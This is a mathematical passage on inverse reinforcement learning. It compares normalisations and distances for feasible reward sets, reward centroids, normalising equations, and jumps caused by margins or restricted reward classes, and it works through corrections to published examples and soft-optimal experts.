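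After the subtraction, a reward may no longer be exactly feasible. In the example, subtracting 0.4 from the reward of $a$ would reduce it to 1, but subtracting 1.3, and nothing from the reward of $b$, would reduce it to 0.1. In the true model $a$ would then be worth 0.9 and $b$ would be worth 1, so the reward would no longer explain the expert's choice. Lazzati and colleagues make this criticism in *Offline Inverse RL*. These rewards guarantee only that the expert is nearly optimal, although the 0 and −1 reward described earlier always makes the expert exactly optimal.

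### Measuring error relative to the size of the reward

In the same paper, Lazzati and colleagues let rewards be any real numbers. The obstacle, as shown earlier, is that the Hausdorff distance between two unrestricted feasible sets is either zero or infinite. They remove it by dividing the error by the size of the larger reward:

$$d_\infty(r,\hat r)=\frac{1}{M(r,\hat r)}\sum_{h=1}^H\max_{s,a}|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|,\qquad M(r,\hat r)=\max\{\|r\|_\infty,\|\hat r\|_\infty\},$$

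where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $r$, and the distance is 0 if both rewards are zero everywhere. In the example, the only change is 0.4 at stage 1 and the larger reward has size 1.4, so the distance between $(1,1,1,-1)$ and $(1.4,1,1,-1)$ is about 0.29.

Multiplying both rewards by the same positive number leaves this distance unchanged. A true reward 1,000 times as large has a partner 1,000 times as large at the same distance of 0.29, so large rewards no longer make the Hausdorff distance infinite. Two rewards can be up to $2H$ apart, but the distance between two feasible sets is at most $H$, because both contain the zero reward and no reward is further than $H$ from it.

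Multiplying only one of the rewards does change the distance. For example, $(1,1,1,-1)$ and $(10,10,10,-10)$ favour the same policies, but they differ by 9 at each of the two stages, and the larger one has size 10, so their distance is $18/10=1.8$. The maximum for two stages is 4, which is the distance between $(1,1,1,-1)$ and its negative. The normaliser makes errors relative, but rewards that differ only in scale still count as different. Dividing each reward by its own size before comparing them would remove this difference, since both would become $(1,1,1,-1)$.

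Lazzati and colleagues prove that a small distance still limits the loss of an agent trained on the recovered reward. From any state and stage, the agent's loss under the true reward, divided by $M$, is at most $2d_\infty$. This bound can be very loose for two rewards that differ only in scale, because the actual loss is then zero.

One side effect of dividing by a size that depends on both rewards is that the triangle inequality fails. With one stage and two actions, the rewards $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at distance 2, but each is at distance only 0.5 from $(2,0)$. A proof that combines several sources of error therefore has to allow for a total error larger than the sum of the separate errors. Lazzati and colleagues show that a weaker version of the inequality still holds, and call their distance a semimetric for this reason.

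The other side effect is that, under the relative distance, a non-zero reward does not get close to the zero reward, however small its entries are. For example, $(0.001,0.001,0.001,-0.001)$ is at distance 2 from the zero reward, as is $(1,1,1,-1)$. With the fixed interval and absolute errors, the first distance would be 0.001, so a feasible reward with tiny entries would always be close to some reward in any feasible set, namely the zero reward.

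The paper also gives a version of the distance for recorded data. At each stage, it replaces the largest error with an average weighted by how often the policy that collected the data took each action in each state. It then adds the largest error among the state-action pairs that this policy never produces. If the policy takes $a$ nine times in ten, the distance in the example is $0.9\times 0.4/1.4$, or about 0.26.

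Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, weight errors differently again. They add up the expected absolute errors along a run and take the policy for which this total is largest:

$$d(r,\hat r)\;\propto\;\sup_\pi\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi\,|r_h(s_h,a_h)-\hat r_h(s_h,a_h)|.$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that this definition, from the main text, omits a normalising factor. Rewards in that paper lie in $[-1,1]$, so the sum is at most $2H$ even without the factor. For the original reward and its rescaled partner, which is about $(1,0.71,0.71,-0.71)$, a run that starts with $a$ has errors of 0 and then 0.29. A run that starts with $b$ has an error of 0.29 twice, so the distance before normalisation is about 0.57. Errors in states that no policy can reach do not affect this distance, whereas $d_\infty$ includes them like any others.

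### Averaging over a different bounded set

An analyst who needs one policy for a new environment can pick the one that minimises the average loss over all feasible rewards. The set of rewards must be bounded, because the average over an infinite cone doesn't exist. The usual choice is to give equal weight to every feasible reward in the cube $[-1,1]$.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that if we draw a reward uniformly at random from the cube, some deterministic policies are more likely to be optimal than others. The robot's policy, for example, is optimal for a slightly larger share of the cube than the average policy. An analyst who assumes a uniform distribution over rewards therefore assumes, without evidence, that some experts are more common than others.

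The paper replaces the cube with a set defined by values and gaps. It works with processes that never end and have a discount factor $\gamma$. For a deterministic policy $\pi$ that is optimal in every state, the set contains the rewards with

$$|V(s)|\le C_1k_\pi,\qquad 0\le A(s,a)\le C_2,\qquad k_\pi=|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|^{-1/|\mathcal S|},$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. If they are large enough, the set contains the whole cube.

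The factor $k_\pi$ makes the volumes equal. In the coordinates $V$ and $A$, the rewards that belong to $\pi$ form a box. The explicit form, which turns these coordinates into rewards, multiplies every volume by $|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|$. The volume of the rewards that belong to $\pi$ is therefore

$$(2C_1k_\pi)^{|\mathcal S|}\;C_2^{|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)}\;|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|=(2C_1)^{|\mathcal S|}\,C_2^{|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)},$$

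which is the same for every $\pi$. With a finite horizon no such factor is necessary, since the explicit form preserves volume, as noted earlier. If we use the corrected box for the robot, each of its 16 policies is optimal for exactly one sixteenth of the rewards.

The explicit form is linear in $V$ and $A$, so the average reward in such a set, its centroid, is the reward given by the average $V$ and $A$. The values range symmetrically around zero and average to zero. The gap of each action the expert doesn't take ranges from 0 to $C_2$ and averages $C_2/2$. The centroid is therefore 0 for the expert's actions and $-C_2/2$ for all others. Dividing by $C_2/2$ and adding 1 gives a reward of 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for all others.

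The paper requires the expert to be optimal only in the states it visits. In every other state, any action could be the best, and all actions get the same average. After the same conversion, each action's reward is one divided by the number of actions.

This reward doesn't depend on the transitions, so an error in the estimated model can't change it or move it outside an interval. An analyst needs only the demonstrations to compute it. In the example, the centroid is $(0,-2,0,0)$ under both the true and the estimated model, or $(0,-1,0,0)$ after division by 2.

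But unlike the average over the cube, the centroid contains no preference between the good and the bad state. For the true model, the feasible rewards in $[-1,1]$ average about $(0.31,-0.31,0.12,-0.12)$. The expert's choice of $a$ is weak evidence that the good state is worth reaching, because $a$ leads there more often. The centroid loses this evidence because it averages $V$ to zero. The average over the cube keeps it, but also favours some policies over others and depends on the estimated transitions.

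Planning with the centroid minimises the average loss. For each reward, a policy's loss is the best achievable value minus the policy's value. The best achievable value doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the policy's average value. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value is its value under the average reward, which is the centroid. The same holds if the new environment adds constraints, such as a limit on some cost.

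The resulting policy repeats the expert's recorded actions as often as the new environment and the constraints allow. If the expert has visited every state and there are no constraints, copying the expert earns the maximum of 1 at every step, whatever the transitions are. The method is then plain imitation, which a reward function was supposed to improve on. It differs from imitation only if the new environment takes the agent to states without demonstrations or forbids some of the expert's behaviour.

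The paper's simulations use a grid of 100 cells and five actions, four for moving and one for staying put. In one simulation, the expert moves right for a few steps and stops. In the new grid, each moving action has the opposite effect, so the action that moved the agent right now moves it left. The policy from the centroid is similar to a mimicking policy, whose discounted frequencies of states and actions come as close as possible to the expert's in the original grid. The main difference is that the mimicking policy gives more weight to cells where the expert spent more time, while the centroid treats all visited cells alike. Simulations with an expert who mixes several actions give similar results. These are illustrations with a fully known expert policy, and they don't measure how well the chosen policy does under a true reward.

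The volumes are equal in the environment where the expert acted, but the paper notes that they may differ in the new one. The set is therefore neutral about which policy the expert might have shown, but it may not be neutral about which policy is best after the change.

A soft-optimal expert plays better actions more often, with probabilities exponential in their value. If the expert visits every state and $C_2$ is large enough, the centroid is $\log\pi(a|s)$, up to scale, because, as before, each action's reward is a shaping term plus a multiple of its log-probability, and the shaping term averages to zero.

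### Fixing part of the reward with an equation

A normalising equation removes some of the freedom in the reward by requiring a chosen combination of its entries to have a fixed value. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, use one to exclude trivial solutions. They work with costs, which the agent minimises, and with states and actions that vary continuously. In the notation used here, and if the starting distribution covers all states, their condition is

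$$\int A(s,a)\,d(s,a)=1,$$

so the gaps over all states and actions must add up to 1. A constant cost makes all gaps zero and fails the condition. So does the zero cost, and so does any cost that consists only of shaping. The equation is linear in the unknowns, like the conditions for feasibility, so the search for a cost remains a linear problem.

The equation also fixes the scale. If the gaps of a feasible reward have a positive total, exactly one positive multiple of that reward satisfies the equation. In the example, only the gap of $b$ can be positive, so the equation sets it to 1. The original reward has a gap of 0.8, and the multiple of it that satisfies the equation is $(1.25,1.25,1.25,-1.25)$, which is outside $[-1,1]$.

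However, the equation does not restrict shaping, because shaping changes no gap. For example, $(0.5,-0.5,0,0)$ and $(1000.5,999.5,0,0)$ both satisfy it. The normalised set is therefore unbounded, so an equation of this kind cannot replace the interval if the aim is to compare whole sets by absolute error.

Kamoutsi and colleagues seek a single cost and handle the remaining freedom separately. They write the cost and the value function as weighted sums of known functions and require the absolute values of the weights in each sum to total at most $\theta$. This also bounds parameters, but different ones from those in the reward mapping. They then solve a program to find the cost that least violates the feasibility conditions. If the violations are at most $\varepsilon$, the expert's policy is within $\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon$ of optimal under that cost.

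An equation for each state removes more freedom than one equation for the whole problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) requires

$$\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)\qquad\text{for every state }s,$$

where the analyst chooses the weights $\mu(a|s)$, which add up to 1 in each state, and the target $g(s)$. If all the weight is on one action, the equation fixes the reward of that action, which economists call an anchor. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, for example, an anchor action has a reward of zero. Equal weights with $g=0$ make the rewards in each state add up to zero.

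For a soft-optimal expert, these equations select exactly one reward. The paper's argument starts from the reward $\log\pi(a|s)$, which explains such an expert without any knowledge of the transitions. All other rewards that explain the same behaviour add shaping to it, so with discounting they have the form

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,c(s')$$

for some function $c$ of the state. Inserting this into the normalising equation gives

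$$c(s)=g(s)-\sum_a\mu(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)+\gamma\sum_a\mu(a|s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,c(s').$$

This equation has the same form as the one for the value of a fixed policy $\mu$, and with $\gamma<1$ it has exactly one bounded solution. An analyst can therefore estimate $\pi$ by training a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and then solve for $c$, or an equivalent function, with standard regression methods. In the paper's experiments, this procedure recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier method that requires a fixed anchor action. The earlier method had trouble when the expert rarely chose the anchor or when there were many actions.

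With a finite horizon, we can solve for $c$ backwards from the last stage, without discounting. Suppose the expert in the example is soft-optimal under $(1,1,1,-1)$, choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^Q$. Since $Q$ is 1.8 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, the expert plays $a$ with probability $e^{0.8}/(1+e^{0.8})$, or about 0.69. The log-probabilities of $a$ and $b$ are about −0.37 and −1.17.

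In the good and bad states there is only one action, so the equation fixes the reward there directly. If the analyst sets these two rewards and the reward of $b$ to zero, the selected reward is $(0.8,0,0,0)$. If the analyst knows from another source that the good state is worth 1, the bad state −1 and $b$ 1, then $c$ is 2.17 at stage 1, and the reward of $a$ is

$$-0.37+2.17-(0.9\cdot 1-0.1\cdot 1)=1,$$

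so the method recovers the original reward. With the estimated transitions, the term in brackets is 0.4 and the reward of $a$ becomes 1.4, the same overshoot as at the start. With all targets at zero, the error in the transitions has no effect here, because the final states are worth nothing.

The equations select a single reward only because the expert is soft-optimal, which lets us infer the size of the gaps from action frequencies. If the expert is exactly optimal and always plays $a$, we can infer only that the gap of $a$ is zero and that the gap of $b$ is not negative. Fixing the same three rewards then allows the reward of $a$ to be any value from 0.2 upwards, or from 0.2 to 1 if it must lie in the interval.

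If the expert's action is the anchor in every state and its reward is zero, the values $V$ are also zero, and every feasible reward is a pure penalty. The interval then only requires each gap to be at most 1, and the feasible set is the same for any transitions. This avoids the problem of rewards leaving the interval, but it keeps only rewards that, like the centroid, restate what the expert did.

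Choosing the targets $g$ is therefore the important step. They can come from data, as in the paper's example of a medical setting with separate records of patients' states and outcomes under the same behaviour policy. If the outcome measures the reward, its average in each state can serve as $g$, with the policy's action probabilities as weights. Otherwise, $g$ is a convention or an assumption.

The choice of reward doesn't affect comparisons between policies as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that explains the soft-optimal expert. In the example, playing $a$ instead of $b$ gains 0.8 under both $(0.8,0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1,-1)$. In a new environment, the choice of reward can change which action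 is better. If $a$ and $b$ swap their chances of reaching the good state, $a$ is still better by 0.8 under the first reward, but $b$ is better by 0.8 under the second.

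## When does a further requirement leave no bounded reward, or make the set jump?

Many methods accept only some of the feasible rewards. Three common requirements are a margin (a minimum gap for every action that the expert doesn't play), rewards that depend only on the state, and rewards that are the same at every stage. The bounded feasible set is never empty and changes continuously with the transitions, but such requirements can leave it empty or make it jump, meaning that it moves by a fixed distance after an arbitrarily small change in the transitions. Metelli and colleagues give an example of a jump for each requirement. Some of the numbers in their examples are wrong, but the set does jump in all three cases.

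### How large a margin fits in the interval?

A margin means little if rewards are unbounded, because a reward with positive gaps can be scaled up to meet any margin. Restricting rewards to $[-1,1]$ prevents this, so only some margins are attainable.

Suppose the expert plays only $a^E$ in state $s$ at stage $h$. Then $V_h(s)=Q_h(s,a^E)$, so the gap of another action $a$ is

$$A_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a^E)-r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\big(p_h(s'|s,a^E)-p_h(s'|s,a)\big)V_{h+1}(s').$$

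The two rewards differ by at most 2 and each value is at most $H-h$ in absolute value, which gives the limit stated earlier, $2+(H-h)\,\|p_h(\cdot|s,a^E)-p_h(\cdot|s,a)\|_1$.

At the last stage no future rewards remain and the margin can be at most 2, so a margin that is the same at every stage cannot exceed 2. A margin of 2 is always attainable. The reward described earlier, with values 0 and −1, has gaps of 1. Changing its values to 1 for the expert's action and −1 for every other action doubles the gaps to 2.

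Only one reward has a margin of 2 at every stage, the one that gives 1 to the expert's action and −1 to every other action. At the last stage, a margin of 2 requires exactly these rewards. All states then have the same value at that stage, so the margin at the stage before depends only on the immediate rewards, which must also be 1 and −1. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage. An analyst who demands the largest uniform margin therefore gets this reward whatever the transitions are.

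At earlier stages the margin can be larger, but it competes with the margins that follow. For example, the robot's gap in the dock at stage 1 reaches its limit of 3.6 only if the expert earns −1 in the yard at stage 2. The other action there cannot earn less than −1, so the two actions tie. If we require a margin of $\beta$ at stage 2, the expert earns at least $-1+\beta$ in the yard, and the gap in the dock at stage 1 is at most

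$$2+0.8\,\big(1-(-1+\beta)\big)=3.6-0.8\beta.$$

With $\beta=1$ this is 2.8, and with $\beta=2$ it is 2.

A margin also increases the error caused by misrecording the expert's choice. Suppose there is one state, one stage and two actions, and the expert plays $a$ but the analyst records $b$. The true set requires $r(a)-r(b)\ge\beta$, while the estimated set requires $r(b)-r(a)\ge\beta$. The reward $(r(a),r(b))=(1,-1)$ is at distance $1+\beta/2$ from the estimated set, compared with 1 when there is no margin.

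### A margin that disappears

In the next example, the agent starts in $s_0$ and chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$. It then moves to $s_+$ or $s_-$, where it has only one action and stays until the end. Action $a_2$ leads to each state with probability 1/2. The expert plays $a_1$, which leads to $s_+$ with probability $1/2+e$.

The probabilities of the two actions differ by $2e$ in total, so the gap of $a_2$ is at most $2+2e(H-1)$. A reward reaches this limit only if it gives 1 to $a_1$ and −1 to $a_2$, then 1 at every stage in $s_+$ and −1 at every stage in $s_-$.

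Suppose $H=11$ and the analyst requires a margin of 3 at stage 1. If $a_1$ leads to $s_+$ with probability 0.55, the largest possible gap is exactly 3, and only the reward just described achieves it. If the analyst underestimates this probability at all, no reward meets the requirement. For example, with an estimate of 0.549, the largest possible gap is 2.98.

Metelli and colleagues use the same layout with a true probability of $1/2+e$ and an estimate of $1/2-e$. They set the margin to $2+2e(H-1)$ and choose a horizon of at least $1+1/e$, which makes the margin at least 4. Their main text gives both actions in $s_0$ a reward of 0, which would produce a gap of only $2e(H-1)$. Their appendix instead uses rewards of 1 and −1, which produce a gap equal to the margin.

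They conclude that no reward has this margin under the estimated model. But exchanging the rewards of the two successor states restores it. With −1 in $s_+$ and 1 in $s_-$, action $a_1$ again leads to the higher-reward state more often, and the gap is again $2+2e(H-1)$. They miss this because the calculation in the appendix uses 1/2 for the estimated probability instead of $1/2-e$. Their conclusion is correct if the estimate is exactly 1/2, because both actions then have the same effect and the gap cannot exceed 2. The published paper and the preprint by Metelli and colleagues contain the same error.

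The corrected example still shows a jump. Neither set is empty, but every reward in the true set is 1 in $s_+$ and −1 in $s_-$, while every reward in the estimated set is −1 in $s_+$ and 1 in $s_-$. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 2, the largest possible for rewards in this interval. Without a margin, the distance could not exceed 1.

The printed definition of the margin also allows a gap of exactly zero for an unplayed action. Taken literally, it allows the zero reward for any transitions, so the set could never be empty. The appendix proof doesn't use this exception and requires the full margin for $a_2$.

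### Rewards that depend only on the state

If all actions in a state have the same reward, the difference in immediate rewards drops out of the gap:

$$A_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(p_h(s'|s,a^E)-p_h(s'|s,a)\big)V_{h+1}(s').$$

When rewards depend only on the state, the action at the last stage affects no reward, so every gap there is zero. No positive margin is possible at that stage, and the expert's last choice gives no information about the reward. Ng and Russell's program also uses state-only rewards, but it avoids this problem because its process has no last stage.

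For the robot, the four inequalities reduce to one, because the two at stage 2 always hold and both at stage 1 become $0.8\,[r_2(\text{dock})-r_2(\text{yard})]\ge 0$. The gaps at stage 1 can be as large as 1.6.

A jump occurs when the expert's action and another action have almost the same effect. Return to the layout with $s_+$ and $s_-$, now with $H=2$, and suppose that $a_1$ leads to $s_+$ with probability 0.51. The gap of $a_2$ is

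$$0.01\,\big(r_2(s_+)-r_2(s_-)\big),$$

so a state-only reward is feasible exactly when $r_2(s_+)\ge r_2(s_-)$. If the analyst estimates the probability as 0.49, the factor becomes −0.01 and the inequality is reversed.

The reward of 1 in $s_+$ and −1 in $s_-$ is feasible for the true model. The nearest rewards that satisfy the reversed inequality give 0 in both states and are at distance 1 from it. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 1, the largest possible when both sets contain the zero reward. It would still be 1 if the probabilities were 0.5001 and 0.4999, because the inequality depends only on the sign of the factor.

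In their version, Metelli and colleagues give the true model's inequality for the estimated set in the main text. In the appendix they give the correct inequality, but then calculate the distance from a reward of −1 in $s_+$ and 1 in $s_-$, which is infeasible for the true model. Swapping these two values fixes the proof, and their lower bound of 1 is correct.

If rewards may depend on the action, a small correction is enough. Under the reward of 1 in $s_+$ and −1 in $s_-$, action $a_1$ is worth 0.02 in the true model and −0.02 in the estimated one, while $a_2$ is worth 0 in both. Lowering the reward of $a_2$ by 0.02 makes the expert optimal again. A state-only reward can't be corrected this way, because lowering the reward of $a_2$ also lowers the reward of $a_1$ by the same amount.

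The difference matters if someone uses the reward in another environment. If the agent can choose freely between $s_+$ and $s_-$ there, no reward in the estimated set favours $s_+$, although the expert's true reward may strongly favour it.

### Rewards that are the same at every stage

A stage-independent reward can depend on the action, so it can penalize an action that the expert does not play at a given stage. But the penalty then applies at every stage, including those at which the expert plays that action.

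Let $H=2$ and let the agent start in $s_0$. The expert plays $a_1$ at stage 1 and, if still in $s_0$, $a_2$ at stage 2. In $s_0$, the agent stays there with probability $1/2+e$ under $a_1$ and $1/2$ under $a_2$. Otherwise it moves to $s_1$, where only one action is available. Let $x$ and $y$ be the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_0$, and let $z$ be the reward in $s_1$.

At stage 2 the expert's choice of $a_2$ requires $y\ge x$. At stage 1 the choice of $a_1$ requires

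$$x+\big(\tfrac12+e\big)y+\big(\tfrac12-e\big)z\;\ge\;y+\tfrac12y+\tfrac12z,$$

which simplifies to $e(y-z)\ge y-x$. Together the two conditions are

$$e(y-z)\;\ge\;y-x\;\ge\;0.$$

The reward $y$ must be at least $z$ if $e$ is positive and at most $z$ if $e$ is negative. A small error in the estimated probability can therefore reverse the required order of the two rewards.

The reward $x=y=1$, $z=-1$ is feasible for every positive $e$. For a negative $e$, the feasible reward nearest to it is $x=y=z=0$, so the Hausdorff distance is again 1.

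At stage 1, this reward makes $a_1$ worth 1.02 in the true model, where $e=0.01$, and 0.98 in the estimated one, where $e=-0.01$, while $a_2$ is worth 1 in both. If rewards could vary by stage, we would lower the reward of $a_2$ to 0.98 at stage 1 and leave it at 1 at stage 2. Lowering it at both stages would make $a_1$ better than $a_2$ at stage 2, so the expert would no longer be optimal there.

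The largest possible margin is also tiny. A uniform margin of $\beta$ requires $y-x\ge\beta$ and $e(y-z)-(y-x)\ge\beta$. Adding these gives $e(y-z)\ge 2\beta$. Since $|y-z|\le 2$, $\beta$ can be at most $|e|$, compared with 2 when rewards may vary by stage. If both actions return to $s_0$ equally often, no positive margin is possible.

Metelli and colleagues use the same layout with different rewards. In their main text, the expert plays $a_1$ and then $a_2$, but $a_1$ has a reward of 1 and $a_2$ slightly less, so $a_2$ is not optimal at stage 2. The proof in the appendix swaps the roles of the two actions and sets the smaller reward to $1-\epsilon/12$, where $\epsilon$ is the total difference between the true and estimated probabilities. With both changes, the expert is optimal, by a margin of $\epsilon/24$ at stage 1. If the smaller reward were $1-\epsilon/6$, as in the main text, the expert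 would fall short of optimal by $\epsilon/24$ at that stage even after the swap.

They find a distance of at least 1/4. Their starting reward is 1 in $s_0$ and 1/2 in $s_1$, and the estimated model requires the reward in $s_1$ to be at least that of the expert's second action. The nearest reward that satisfies this sets both values to 3/4, although the appendix prints 1/4 instead. The bound is smaller than the distance of 1 found above only because their two starting values are closer together.

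### Why small errors have large effects

In the explicit form, the penalties on unplayed actions don't depend on $V$. When an error in the transitions makes an unplayed action look slightly better than the expert's, a slightly larger penalty corrects it. If the reward is already at −1, we can make room for the larger penalty by moving all the rewards slightly. The three requirements can prevent this correction. State-only rewards have no separate penalties for actions, and stage-independent rewards can't penalise an action at only one stage. A large margin at an early stage can force the rewards to the ends of the interval, which leaves no room for a larger penalty.

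The reward that gives 1 to the expert's action and −1 to all others lets us make this precise. Call it $r^\circ$. All its gaps are 2, whatever the transitions are. Let $\delta$ be the most that replacing the true transitions with the estimated ones can change any gap of any reward in $[-1,1]$. This number tends to zero as the estimate improves. If $r$ is feasible for the true model, its gaps under the estimated model are at least $-\delta$. Now mix in a little of $r^\circ$:

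$$r'=(1-\lambda)\,r+\lambda\,r^\circ,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\delta}{2+\delta}.$$

The mixture $r'$ has gaps of at least $-(1-\lambda)\delta+2\lambda=0$, so it is feasible for the estimated model. Its entries lie in the interval because $r'$ is an average of two rewards whose entries do, and each entry differs from the corresponding entry of $r$ by at most $2\lambda$.

With a uniform margin $\beta<2$, the same calculation gives $\lambda=\delta/(2-\beta+\delta)$, so such a margin never causes a jump if the expert policy is known. The guarantee weakens as the margin approaches 2. With $\delta=0.1$, no entry has to move by more than about 0.18 if $\beta=1$, or by more than 1 if $\beta=1.9$. The margins that caused jumps above were all larger than 2 at stage 1.

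Requiring stage-independent rewards is also safe if the expert always plays the same action in a given state, because $r^\circ$ is then stage-independent too. The example above relied on an expert who switches actions. Requiring state-only rewards rules out $r^\circ$, since it gives different rewards to different actions in the same state.

But another reward may be able to take its place. Suppose some reward in the interval meets the extra requirement and, in the true model, its gaps exceed the required minimum by at least $g>0$ wherever they depend on the transitions. If $\delta\le g$, mixing in a share $\delta/g$ of this reward is enough, so the distance between the two sets is at most $2\delta/g$. In optimisation, the existence of such a reward is called Slater's condition.

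For the robot, the state-only reward of 1 in the dock and −1 in the yard has a $g$ of 1.6. If the analyst estimates the success rate as 0.7 instead of 0.8, the state-only feasible set doesn't change, because under both models the only constraint is that the dock is worth at least as much as the yard at stage 2. In the example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the guarantee doesn't apply, because the largest possible $g$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is at least 0.04.

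An analyst can use a linear program to find the largest $g$ for the estimated model, by maximising the smallest excess gap under the chosen requirement. If this $g$ is much larger than the plausible error in the gaps, the set is stable. A small $g$ suggests that the set may jump but doesn't prove that it will. For a uniform margin of exactly 2, for example, $g$ is zero, but the set contains the same single reward for all transitions.

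Other restrictions can cause the same problem. In their paper on large state spaces, Lazzati and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of given features, and point out that the only feasible one may be zero everywhere. Suppose the only feature gives a final reward of $\theta$ in $s_+$ and $-\theta$ in $s_-$, and all earlier rewards are zero. In one starting state, the expert's action leads to $s_+$ with probability 0.9 and the alternative with probability 0.5. In another, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.5. Any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the analyst estimates the 0.51 as 0.49, the second state requires $\theta\le 0$ while the first still requires $\theta\ge 0$, so only the zero reward is left, despite the clear evidence from the first state.

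Metelli and colleagues conclude from their examples that estimating the transitions cannot recover such restricted sets efficiently. This is correct in the worst case. The probability in the state-only example can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, so no fixed number of samples is enough to find the right sign in every problem. For a particular problem with a large $g$, the estimated set does approach the true one. They add in a footnote that the jumps are a limitation of this way of posing the problem and don't imply that state-only rewards are unlearnable in general. The state-only example supports this caution, because the reward that the estimated set excludes is nearly feasible. The expert would lose only 0.02 by playing $a_1$ under the estimated model.

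## What if the expert is not exactly optimal?

Dividing a reward function by a positive number to fit it within the bounds works only because rescaling doesn't change which actions are exactly optimal. If an expert instead picks the better of two actions 80% of the time because it is worth about 1.4 more, halving the reward would lower the predicted rate to 67%, which doesn't match the observed behaviour. When the expert's predicted behaviour depends on the reward's scale like this, the feasible set is no longer a cone. Shrinking a reward to fit the interval may make it infeasible, and the bounded feasible set can be empty.

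### Soft-optimal experts

A soft-optimal expert maximises the expected total reward plus a bonus at each stage, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choice of action. The number $\lambda>0$ sets the degree of randomness. The expert's values and policy satisfy

$$V_h(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q_h(s,a)/\lambda},\qquad \pi_h(a|s)=e^{(Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s))/\lambda},$$

where $Q$ has its usual definition, except that the values now include the bonuses. Taking the logarithm of the policy and substituting for $Q$ gives the explicit form, the finite-horizon version of the formula used earlier with the normalising equations:

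$$r_h(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_h(a|s)+V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s'),\qquad V_{H+1}=0.$$

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that for any choice of $V$, exactly one reward has $V$ as its soft value and $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy. The main theorem is for processes that never end, and the paper also gives a finite-horizon version.

For an optimal expert, the formula contained penalties of any size on unplayed actions. Here the term $\lambda\log\pi$ replaces them, and the observed frequencies determine it. Only the $H|\mathcal S|$ values remain free, so the feasible set is the subspace of pure shaping rewards, shifted by $\lambda\log\pi$. If every state has the same number of actions, doubling a reward in the set takes it out of the set unless the expert always plays every action equally often. This is because doubling the reward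 doubles the log odds at the last stage where the expert prefers some actions to others. The zero reward was feasible for every optimal expert, but here it is feasible only for this uniformly random expert.

### How strong a preference can a bounded reward explain?

The log odds between two actions are the difference in their $Q$-values divided by $\lambda$. With rewards in $[-1,1]$, the immediate rewards differ by at most 2. To bound the rest, suppose again that every state has the same number of actions, $|\mathcal A|$, and let $n=H-h$ be the number of stages after the current one. No policy can collect more than $n(1+\lambda\log|\mathcal A|)$ in rewards and bonuses, and a uniformly random policy collects at least $n(-1+\lambda\log|\mathcal A|)$. The soft values at the next stage therefore differ by at most $2n$, because the bonuses cancel. Adding the two parts gives

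$$\log\frac{\pi_h(a|s)}{\pi_h(b|s)}\;\le\;\frac{2(H-h+1)}{\lambda}.$$

An expert reaches this limit if $a$ has reward 1 and leads to a state where every later reward is 1, while $b$ has reward −1 and leads to a state where every later reward is −1. If some states have more actions than others, the bonuses don't cancel and the limit is higher.

With one decision, two actions and $\lambda=1$, the odds of playing one action over the other can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, so no reward in $[-1,1]$ explains an expert who plays one action more than about 88% of the time. An expert who plays it 95% of the time needs a reward difference of 2.94, for example 1.47 and −1.47. Dividing both rewards by 1.47 brings them into the interval, at 1 and −1, but lowers the predicted frequency to 88%.

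A proof in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* uses almost the same example, with one state, two actions and $\lambda=1$. Given one action's reward, the log odds determine the other's, so the bounded feasible set is a line segment. The possible values of either reward span an interval of length 2 if the expert plays both actions equally often, and $2-\log 2$, or about 1.31, if it plays them in the ratio 1 to 2. The paper uses this difference to show that the cube's bias, described earlier, also affects stochastic policies. By the same calculation, the length reaches zero when the log odds reach 2, and the feasible set is empty beyond that.

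With more stages, a strong preference at one stage can limit how strong preferences can be at another, as with margins. For the robot with $\lambda=1$, the log odds of staying in the dock at stage 1 can reach 3.6, which means staying 97% of the time. But this requires all rewards at stage 2 to be 1 in the dock and −1 in the yard, so the robot must be indifferent between its actions at that stage. If the robot instead chooses its preferred action 75% of the time in both places at stage 2, the maximum log odds at stage 1 fall to $3.6-0.8\log 3$, about 2.7, which means staying 94% of the time.

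A linear program can check whether a whole policy is compatible with bounded rewards, because the explicit form is linear in $V$. It finds the smallest $B$ for which some $V$ puts every reward in $[-B,B]$. If $B\le 1$, the bounded feasible set is not empty. In the 95% example, $B$ is 1.47, so the set is empty.

### Is the interval too small, or is λ too large?

Multiplying both the reward and $\lambda$ by the same number leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so only the ratio of the interval's width to $\lambda$ matters. If $\lambda$ is known, restricting rewards to $[-1,1]$ loses generality because it assumes a limit on how strong the expert's preferences can be. The restriction is not a problem when $\lambda$ is unknown and the expert plays every action with positive probability, because the reward $\lambda\log\pi_h(a|s)$ then lies in the interval for every small enough $\lambda$.

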